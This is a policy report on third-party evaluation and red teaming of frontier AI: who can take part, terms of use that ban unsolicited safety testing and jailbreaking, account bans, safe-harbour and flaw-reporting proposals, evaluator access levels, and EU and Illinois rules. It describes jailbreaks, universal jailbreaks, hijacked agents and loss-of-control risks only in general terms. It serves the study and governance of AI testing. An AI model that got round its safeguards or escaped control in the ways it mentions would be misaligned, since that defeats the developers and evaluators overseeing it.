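Newcomers can't simply pick up a standard set of tools either. Only 7% of respondents in the 2022 survey said their audits followed a standard framework with standard tools, and 38% used none of the ready-made tools the survey asked about. Large companies have released more tools since then. At an online workshop in October 2024, which Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy helped organise, the head of Microsoft's AI red team described PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), a free Python toolkit for red teaming. It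 mainly helps people who can already write code.

People can use prompt templates without programming. Ren and colleagues cite a finding by Dominique and colleagues that templates improved the performance of red teamers without expertise. The Korean graduates who tested chatbots for prejudice also had templates, and they rated their own performance highly. Templates have had the most encouraging results of any remedy so far, but they help people provoke bad replies from a chatbot, which is only one part of frontier evaluation. They would not, for example, help a psychologist judge whether a company's internal monitoring works.

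Eleven of 15 red teamers in the Chinese study had high hopes for fully automated tools but chose not to rely on the ones available, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One thought that experts from many fields should first supply examples and principles for the tools to build on. That would give non-programmers a role, though it might be brief if the company stopped consulting them once the tool worked.

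### Language and location

An evaluator's location affects what testing costs. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who use less common languages pay more for the same amount of useful output, and providers usually charge in dollars, so a fall in the local currency raises the price further.

Location also affects who decides what counts as harm. One interviewee for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* was working abroad and couldn't tell whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law at home was different. Another was building a test for stigmas, and his team kept only those that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. They would probably have left out a stigma like the Korean one about regional universities.

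When people elsewhere do take part, they often supply material for a test that someone else designs and runs. Hospitals in five African countries provided ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions are among its authors, but they are credited only with collecting images. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of expensive computers can't explain this division of work.

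Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in three joint tests by the international network of government AI institutes. In the second, early in 2025, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya labelled and analysed the Kiswahili replies. In the third, in July, Kenyan researchers also wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published reports contain no record of Kenya running a model. The automated judges in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Most Telugu and Hindi speakers live in India, which has no institute in the network.

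The reports don't show Canada running a model either, so poverty isn't the whole explanation. Both countries may have been content with this arrangement, but the documents can't show whether they were. Adan and colleagues plan to interview the participants, which should help.

They propose giving each institute direct access to the models, several years of resources, and responsibility for at least one family of tests, including how to score it. Nobody has tried all of this yet. When they checked Kenya's role in the third exercise against five such conditions, they found that three were partly met and one was not met, and there was too little public information to judge the fifth. Still, Kenya went from labelling replies to writing tasks within a few months, which suggests that these roles can change quickly.

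### Security vetting

In published studies, evaluators have said much less about security vetting. The ten unmet needs that Costanza-Chock and colleagues reported don't include clearance to see sensitive material, probably because an auditor of hiring software seldom needs it. But a thorough frontier evaluation may require unpublished information about a model's training and monitoring, as well as a version of the model with weaker safeguards, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so developers have reason to vet evaluators first.

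These checks could easily narrow the range of people who become evaluators. A small patients' group may have no security procedures to document, unlike a large consultancy. Government evaluators may need a national clearance, which is often hard for foreigners to get. These effects are plausible, but the studies in the table can't show how common they are, since people who fail a check rarely become evaluators.

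The Frontier Model Forum has a principle of giving assessors only the sensitive material they need. Developers could exclude fewer people by also vetting only the assessors who need that material. On a mixed team, one vetted member could run the dangerous tests while the others helped design them and judged the harmless parts. The studies don't report anyone trying this.

### Personal contacts

One of the two women in the Chinese study got her place on a red team through a senior man who had worked there before her. A single case proves little, but the way researchers found their interviewees also suggests that personal contacts matter in this field. Ren and colleagues and Rismani and colleagues both asked interviewees to suggest others, a common method when a field has no public list of its members.

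Choosing evaluators through contacts saves developers time. Ahmad told the October 2024 workshop that it is hard to build trust in evaluators because no clear framework shows which of them are reliable, and on what subjects. Without one, a colleague's recommendation is useful, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it favours people who already have connections. Developers decide whom to trust, so evaluators still depend on what *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls "the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies."

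Formal accreditation could replace some of these recommendations. Costanza-Chock and colleagues suggested considering it, but their survey respondents ranked it among the three least popular of 13 possible regulations. Auditors may not want another hurdle, and an expensive certificate could exclude the same people. A public directory, like the catalogue of 438 people that Costanza-Chock and colleagues compiled for their survey, would be cheaper and wouldn't exclude anyone.

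At the October workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence called for a pipeline to train new evaluators that would involve lawyers and auditors as well as AI specialists. Among developers, OpenAI has a network of outside red teamers, and one Chinese company recruits unusually aggressive users to attack its systems. The Chinese company's approach brings in outsiders, but it selects them for persistence rather than firsthand experience of harm.

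### Organisations that ignore what evaluators find

In the 2022 survey, 80% of auditors had recommended at least one change that the organisation didn't make. Of 43 auditors, 28 had no commitment from the organisation to fix problems within a set time.

Findings from people without a technical background may be especially hard to act on, because someone has to turn them into changes to a system. The audit lead at the social media company had seen workshops produce "lots of sticky notes put places, and maybe a couple of product tweaks". The lead said none of it ever reached the model, the code or the data. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said at the National Academies workshop that front-line workers and community members who take part rarely have a real say in how a system is measured.

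But organisations resist technical findings too. A red teamer in China told Ren and colleagues that his team had broken into a weather prediction system and paused the sensors that fed it. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop, even though this was the kind of flaw engineers understand. Another red teamer said that, five days into a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. These findings were all expensive to fix. If cost is the main reason organisations ignore evaluators, teaching social scientists to write like engineers won't make much difference.

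Starting red teaming earlier might help. Eleven of the people interviewed in China said red teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release, when any serious change would delay the launch. Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teamers throughout development. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view after 26 interviews and visits to three public events. According to the MacArthur Foundation's summary, *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI*, red teaming can be more effective when it shapes a system still in development.

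Organisations have tried mixed teams, with uneven results. Microsoft's AI red team works with outside experts on particular harms. A Chinese company developing a therapy chatbot asked psychologists to advise on its training, but a member of the company's red team said the psychologists didn't understand how generative AI worked. Their clinical questionnaires were sound, yet they confused or annoyed users when a chatbot asked the questions, so the company shortened them. The company was probably right that users would not finish a long questionnaire, though a shorter one may miss things. The team needed psychologists, engineers and users to decide the length together.

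To explore a more structured way to hold such discussions, Rismani and colleagues showed their interviewees two methods from safety engineering, which has helped reduce accidents in aviation and medical devices. In one, failure mode and effects analysis, a team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. For example, engineers might score a chatbot's clumsy reply to a suicidal user as 4, 3 and 5, for a product of 60. If a clinician persuades them that the severity is 10, the product rises to 150 and the problem gets higher priority.

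This gives a clinician's opinion a definite effect on a company's priorities, but only if the clinician is invited to give it. The other method, system theoretic process analysis, starts by identifying everyone with a stake in the system and what they value, which makes them harder to overlook. The interviewees thought both methods could give risk assessment a useful structure, but doubted that either would fit easily into such a fast-moving industry. These were first impressions, so the study can't show whether either method would change who takes part or what a company fixes.

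## Terms of access for outside researchers and proposals for a safe harbour

Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, but some account rules restrict safety testing. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as terrorism and weapons development.

OpenAI doesn't define unsolicited safety testing. A later passage, on using its models to train other models, permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits. This may mean that researchers can measure how many medical questions ChatGPT gets right but need an invitation to try to make it behave badly. Even then, it is unclear whether a psychologist could write to ChatGPT as a depressed teenager to see how it replies. She wouldn't be circumventing any safeguard, but she would clearly be testing its safety without being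 asked.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, also forbid people to extract ChatGPT's output automatically. A researcher would therefore break the terms by using a script to put 5,000 questions to the app that most people use. OpenAI's programming interface is built for scripts, but a 2025 version of the business terms that cover it contains the same ban on bypassing safeguards.

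Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The ban also covers instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, which fairly describes what the South Korean graduates did when they tried to make chatbots disparage regional universities. The same exercise on Claude would therefore probably need Anthropic's permission.

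These rules exist because a company can't tell from a single message whether someone asking for a nerve agent recipe is a chemist checking the safeguards or a person who wants to make the nerve agent.

### Account bans and legal threats

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow down or limit the account, or close it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Most of these users were presumably not researchers, but at that rate staff can hardly investigate each user's motives. Banned users are not allowed to open another account, and other customers are not allowed to share theirs with them, so a ban on one student could become a problem for a whole laboratory.

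OpenAI may suspend anyone who breaks its rules or whose use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". Users who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal to its support team.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, but it does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from signing up again.

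A developer could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Lawyers disagree about how far either law covers someone who tricks a chatbot with words. But in 2024, OpenAI responded to a copyright lawsuit from *The New York Times* by arguing that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather its evidence. Midjourney's terms at the time warned people who knowingly infringed copyright at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

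Longpre and colleagues don't describe any case of an AI developer suing a safety researcher, but the mere possibility of a lawsuit can deter research. They cite a 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them.

The same ban or threat harms some people much more than others. A professor who loses an account can ask the university's lawyers for help, use a colleague's results and perhaps call someone at the company. A freelance translator who tests chatbots in Yoruba in the evenings may lose the account she also uses for paid work. OpenAI's terms add a risk for small organisations, which must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over their use of the service. Because of that risk, a small patients' charity might sensibly decide not to test at all.

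This is mostly an inference, because the direct evidence comes from informal discussions among Longpre's team and their colleagues. Some of them chose milder attacks than they would have liked, waited for someone else to go first, or shared their findings only with personal contacts. All of them had decided to do safety research anyway. The team acknowledges that the sample leaves out people who gave up or never had access, who would be the best witnesses.

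They also note that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely at the time. That may have helped researchers who were confident enough to risk breaking them, or who knew someone who had. Others worked on models they could download, such as Meta's Llama 2, because a developer can't easily cut off access to a model that runs on the researcher's own computer. As a result, researchers did a lot of work on a few models, for reasons that had little to do with which models were most dangerous.

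### Researcher programmes and bounties

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describe schemes that give outside researchers free credits. Both companies also pay for certain discoveries, under the rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and in an announcement by OpenAI (2026).

| Route | Who may take part | What they get | Main limits |
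|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher programme | People at universities or other research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | Public models only, and the usage policies still apply |
| Anthropic researcher programme | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | $1,000 in credits, rarely more | Public models only, and the usage policy still applies |
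| Anthropic model safety bounty | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts and who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Permission to attack, free model access, and up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | Biological threats only, and no publication of findings without consent |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Researchers who apply | Rewards for flaws such as a hijacked AI agent or leaked company secrets | Jailbreaks don't count, except in occasional private campaigns |

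In all four, the company decides who gets in or what counts. OpenAI reviews applications for credits every three months and issues them four to six weeks after a review ends, so a researcher who applies in early July may wait until November. Anthropic reviews its applications monthly. It sometimes receives thousands of them in a week and doesn't reply to the people it rejects. Neither programme accepts applicants from countries where the company doesn't offer its models.

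The credits are useful to researchers with no budget, and OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with few resources. But neither programme protects anyone from a ban. Anthropic advises red teamers who need an exemption from its usage policy to apply for the bounty or, if they already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee, to ask that person to start an internal approval process. The second option formally favours people who know someone at the company. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported an impression that researchers who knew OpenAI employees got into its programmes more easily.

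The bounties suit security specialists best, because they mainly reward hijacking an agent or finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any question. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a definite fix. A clinician who found that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous dose might qualify. A sociologist who found that it gave women less ambitious careers advice than it gave men would be less likely to, because bias seldom has one definite fix.

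Longpre and colleagues compared developers' policies in March 2024 and found no researcher access programme for Google's Gemini and no evidence of an appeals process for banned users. Meta had a researcher programme, but it protected only security research, and Meta kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

OpenAI is more generous to scientists who want to use its models than to those who want to test them. In July 2026 it announced free access to ChatGPT's advanced features for 100,000 academic researchers, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

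### A safe harbour in two parts

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two public promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts. Both would cover research into any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or dangerous instructions, as well as conventional security flaws.

Under the legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue or threaten to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. The developer treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under the copyright act, and waives any conflicting terms of use. If someone else sues the researcher, the developer makes it known that the work was done in good faith.

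The technical safe harbour deals with account bans. The developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers an independent and timely review of research proposals, runs a transparent appeals process, and restores accounts that it closed by mistake. It also promises not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users or looking at private data, and report flaws promptly. They must also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so the developer has time to fix the problem.

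A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people do, and that anyone who claims it must be able to show afterwards that they followed the rules. Someone who asked for a malware recipe and then used it would have no defence. This answer works well for the legal promise, because a court has time to examine the evidence. It is less convincing for the technical promise, because a model could give a terrorist instructions for a bioweapon long before he loses his protection.

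The paper therefore offers two ways to decide whose account to protect. Developers could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through their access keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's user data. Alternatively, developers could keep control of access and give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal.

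A rough calculation suggests that approving researchers in advance would be more practical than identifying them on appeal. If one in 1,000 of the accounts that Anthropic banned in late 2025 had belonged to a researcher, 1,450 researchers would have been banned in six months, or about eight a day. A small team could handle eight appeals a day, but many other banned users would have an incentive to claim that they were researchers too. With advance approval, the team could check each claim against a list of approved researchers.

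But advance approval could still exclude people with no university to vouch for them, such as freelance translators. The paper suggests having an American programme, the National AI Research Resource, vouch for researchers at first, then adding nonprofits and trusted academic organisations abroad. The effect on participation would depend on which organisations developers accepted, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a very short list would be a severe limitation.

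A developer's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal charges. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images, whatever the purpose, so only governments can provide a safe harbour for that research.

### The precedent from computer security

People who look for flaws in ordinary software once faced the same threats, and some still do. In 2022, after years of campaigning by security researchers, the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Many companies also publish rules for reporting flaws and promise not to sue people who follow them.

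The precedent shows that companies can protect outside researchers who attack their products and still stay in business. But the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Someone who gets a chatbot to encourage an eating disorder may not have found a security flaw in the legal sense, as a researcher who breaks into a database clearly has, even though the chatbot's flaw could easily be more harmful.

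### How much of the safe harbour exists

OpenAI was the first to act, extending its existing safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper. In a 2024 version of its bounty policy, OpenAI promised to protect "model issues research" that followed the policy. The company's current ban on unsolicited safety testing is hard to reconcile with that promise, and a cautious researcher would probably obey the ban.

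OpenAI also grants case-by-case exceptions to its usage policies, but only to approved partners, for approved uses and under set conditions. A safe harbour, by contrast, protects anyone who follows its rules, without their having to ask.

Anthropic protects some security testing, but its security bounty rules exclude jailbreaks and harmful content. The company generally presumes that people who follow the rules are acting in good faith, but it reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide. Longpre and colleagues singled out this kind of clause as the most important thing to change, because it makes a researcher who embarrasses the company depend on the company's opinion of her motives.

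In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard pledge that any of its customers can adopt. Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties make claims against them. These terms are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but the announcement includes no commitment on account bans. It names no frontier developer as an adopter, although it lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer.

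Developers have adopted parts of the legal safe harbour, mostly for security research, but little of the technical safe harbour beyond OpenAI's appeals. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) write in a policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, that companies discourage safety research "by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers". For most researchers, losing an account is a more immediate worry than being sued, because banning them takes a company seconds rather than the years needed for a lawsuit.

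### Reporting a flaw

Protection is of limited use if researchers have nowhere to report what they find. Longpre and 33 other researchers addressed this problem in a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, says they came from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. The institute has long campaigned for similar protection for people who study social media.

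At the time, people usually either emailed a flaw to the developer and heard nothing more, or posted it on social media to shame the company. Longpre told Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) that neither approach ensures a fix. The paper has three proposals:

- Researchers report flaws on a standard form, with enough detail for others to reproduce them.
- Developers adopt the legal and technical safe harbours.
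- A new Disclosure Coordination Center passes each report to every affected company and tracks publicly what the companies do about it.

The third matters because a trick that works on one chatbot may well work on others trained in similar ways, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves users of the rest at risk.

Some of this now exists as software. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe FLARE-AI, a free reporting website. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they required different information and used incompatible categories of harm. Filing the same flaw with a dozen organisations could take a day or more. On FLARE-AI, a person fills in six required fields, or up to 30 to give more detail, and chooses who should receive the report. The site doesn't accept child sexual abuse material, which can be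 illegal even to possess, and directs people to the proper authorities instead.

According to Zhu and colleagues, even experienced researchers often don't know where to report a flaw, so a single form could help insiders as well as newcomers. People filling it in don't have to decide first whether a disturbing reply is a "vulnerability" or an "incident". But the site launched in July 2026 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, security bodies and child safety specialists. They don't mention consulting clinicians or patients' groups, whose reports might need different questions.

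A better form also can't make a company respond, and Casper and colleagues found that adequate public responses are rare. The proposed centre would make it easier to see when a company hasn't responded, which is probably the most that a reporting system without legal powers can do.

### Levels of access for invited evaluators

Third-party evaluators who work by agreement with a developer have little reason to worry about bans, but they have to negotiate what they may see and for how long. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time.

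Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model messages and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal calculations, or retrain it on new examples to find out whether it has hidden abilities. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all the internal calculations, and might look for signs that the model represents a statement as a lie while making it.

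Grey-box access can help an evaluator detect rare replies that black-box testing might miss. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous three-word reply once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Grey-box access can include the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If those are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 for the three words, the evaluator can multiply them to get 0.001 without repeated attempts. This works only for wordings the evaluator thinks to check, and a dangerous answer can usually take many forms.

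Information covers the training data, how the developer has set the model up for users, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. For each of these, Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. They then combine the three parts into levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including versions that don't refuse requests | Adds retraining on the evaluator's own data and word probabilities | Adds all internal calculations and direct access to the safety filters |
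| Information | Hidden instructions to the model, topics in the training data, how the safeguards perform | Adds detailed methods for the developer's own tests | Adds the make-up of the training data and full internal reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | The largest jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

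Even AL1 gives far more access than an ordinary account. An independent researcher can't turn off the safety filters and sees the model only after its release, and her only advantage is having more time.

The 20-day figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice, but evaluators have often had much less time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release (elsewhere the paper gives the period as one week). In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but will struggle to design a new test or repeat one that failed. A short deadline is harder for a newcomer than for METR or Apollo, because a team that has tested ten earlier models already has its tools.

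Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as giving evaluators too little time to rerun tests, but they set its minimum at 20 business days, the same as for AL2. They worked from public documents, so developers may have given some evaluators more access than the paper records. In January 2026, they thought developers could provide AL2, and they knew of no case of white-box access to a closed model. Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's.

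### What different disciplines need

The three levels suit technical evaluators best, because each one gives a deeper look inside the model than the last. Other disciplines need a different mixture. Charnock and colleagues say that a developer needn't give the same level of access for every part.

An interpretability researcher, who studies a model's internal workings, needs the white-box access of AL3. A virologist can do a lot with AL1 if it includes a version of the model that answers dangerous questions, but she may need much longer than 20 business days. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took about 40 business days, not counting recruitment. To allow time for a trial like that before release, the developer would have to share an early version of the model or delay the launch.

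A version without safeguards would often mislead a clinician, because patients talk to the version with safeguards. She needs the app itself, long conversations that may stretch over weeks, and some idea of what people in distress write. None of the three levels includes user data, presumably because the paper is about dangerous capabilities. Users' conversations about their health are private, so a developer can't simply hand them over. OpenAI and Anthropic instead gave Transluce anonymised patterns, though the evaluator then has to trust the company's choice of patterns.

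A researcher studying the working conditions of data labellers needs to know which contractors the developer used, but may not need access to the model. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, naming those contractors counts as comprehensive disclosure about training data, alongside some of a developer's most valuable secrets. A developer that made researchers qualify for each level in order might refuse to name a contractor because the researcher hadn't qualified for access to the model's internals.

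### Security and confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Researchers have shown that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and deeper access might help someone copy part of the model. An evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards, or their notes on how to defeat the filters could leak. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

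Charnock and colleagues think technical safeguards can deal with much of this. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run even white-box tests through a controlled interface, so that nobody outside holds a copy. It can also log everything an evaluator does and issue accounts that expire automatically. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer, could let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but they are still cumbersome and handle very large computations inefficiently.

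A developer and its outside evaluators can also sign a non-disclosure agreement and limit each evaluator to the material their task requires. For the most sensitive documents, the developer can provide a reading room on its premises, as companies in other industries do for inspectors. A non-disclosure agreement that protects dangerous information, such as a bioweapon recipe, can also prevent evaluators from publishing results that embarrass the developer. A narrower agreement would name the secrets it covers and leave the evaluator free to publish everything else.

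All of this takes up the developer's staff time, which is scarce just before a release. The paper suggests that developers appoint one person to deal with evaluators and use standard terms instead of negotiating each contract. Standard terms would help small organisations most, because they can least afford a lawyer.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh these drawbacks, since companies already arrange outside evaluations that no law requires. But these voluntary evaluations show only that developers find them worthwhile with the access they give now, possibly because that access is so limited.

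The choice of safeguard affects who can take part. A doctor in Nairobi who can't get a visa can't use a reading room in San Francisco, but she could work from home over a monitored connection to the developer's servers.

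## Laws, standards and institutions that call for outside evaluators

An invited evaluator usually negotiates terms with one developer at a time. A law or shared standard can set the terms for many evaluators, including who counts as qualified. By December 2026, there were four texts intended to do some of this, with very different provisions.

AI companies can sign the commitments in the *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most powerful models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, requires annual audits from 2028. The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators on 18 September 2026. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026.

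| | Code of Practice | SB 315 | White House Accord | Open letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but helps companies comply with a binding law | Binding | Voluntary | None |
| Who faces outside evaluation | Companies that sign and make the most advanced models | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Six companies | All frontier companies |
| What the outsider examines | The model | Whether the company obeyed the act and its own safety framework | Whether the company's controls work | Models, serious incidents and company practices |
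| Access owed | The model, information, computing power and enough time | Unredacted documents needed for the audit | None reported | The same as senior staff who assess risk |
| Variety of expertise | Technical skill and subject knowledge in each team | Not required | None reported | Several organisations with differing viewpoints |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models pose. The Code is a voluntary guide to doing so, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models carry "systemic risk". This is, roughly, the risk that a model's most powerful capabilities could cause widespread harm in the EU.

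A company that signs the Code promises to have outsiders evaluate such a model for each systemic risk before release. Four risks always count as systemic: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. The company must also consider other risks, and the AI Office's examples include public mental health, discrimination and the concentration of power. None of the evaluators on the 2023 list or in the 2026 tally tested for concentration of power, so the Code gives companies a reason to look for an evaluator who can. But the company decides which of these other risks are systemic, and it needs no outside evaluator for the ones it leaves out.

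To qualify, an outside evaluator needs "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and must be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". It must also have proper information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. Under the AI Office's separate definition of independence, the evaluator can't depend on the company for money, operations or management, and the company can't control its conclusions. Both individuals and organisations can qualify.

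A virologist who has never evaluated a model therefore has the right subject knowledge but does not qualify on her own. She could still join a team that has evaluated one. The Code asks every evaluation team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, to reach a "holistic and multi-disciplinary understanding". Suitable credentials include a doctorate, the design of a widely used test, or three years' work in a relevant field. By that standard, a psychiatric nurse with three years on a ward could help test for risks to mental health.

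Someone who has lived through psychosis would have trouble claiming a place on the same team. Their best chance to take part comes earlier, when the company gathers background information about a risk. The AI Office suggests many ways to do this, including community consultations and interviews with lay people, including vulnerable groups. However, a company could choose other suggested methods instead, such as web searches and market analysis.

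Evaluators should get, as appropriate, the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results and enough computing power to repeat a test that fails. These terms are generous and fall somewhere between the AL2 and AL3 levels that Charnock and colleagues describe, but a company could cite the words "as appropriate" to argue for less access.

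The first of two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher than the earlier model on simple tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and the company must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. New frontier models usually score higher, so this exemption mostly helps smaller releases. It suits dangerous capabilities better than social harms, because a less capable model can easily give worse answers to a person in crisis.

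The second exemption is for a company that searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that uses this exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty of having no outside evaluation when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The think tank interface had recommended a similar rule, with an exemption only after a four-week search. One of its reasons was that the rule would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market.

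A public call for evaluators should help people who don't know anyone at the company. But the company judges who is qualified, and the more experience it requires, the more likely it is to find nobody. The model then has no outside evaluator, even though a less experienced one would have been better than none.

After release, a signatory must also give free access to "an adequate number" of independent evaluators and publish the criteria for choosing them. This access covers the most capable public version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. It can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, about half the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues described as usual.

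This comes close to the safe harbour those researchers proposed, including the protection against account bans, but it covers only evaluators the company has accepted. A freelance translator who tests a chatbot from her own account is not protected unless she applies and is accepted.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither requires them to hire an auditor.

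SB 315 applies to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay a third party to check each year that it has complied with the framework. An auditor could check compliance without querying the model. If the framework leaves out a test that a biologist would consider essential, the developer can skip the test and still pass the audit.

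The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk so narrowly that its law gives auditors little reason to hire a clinician. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaped control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, they would probably not count, because each death would be a separate incident and the chatbot would have done none of these three things.

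An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring a few AI safety researchers. That would bring a new profession into the field, but not necessarily anyone who knows about viruses or power grids.

Illinois's independence rule is also looser than the EU's. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer pays it. An auditor that earned nearly all its income from one developer would presumably count as financially dependent under the EU definition, but it might be acceptable in Illinois, depending on how a court read "financial interest".

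Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer can make them read the material on its premises, forbid them to take notes and bind them to confidentiality. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as it describes what it redacted and why.

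The audit report has to list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have. If developers leave the names in, researchers will be able to look up the auditors' training and count how many come from each discipline, which is rarely possible with today's system cards.

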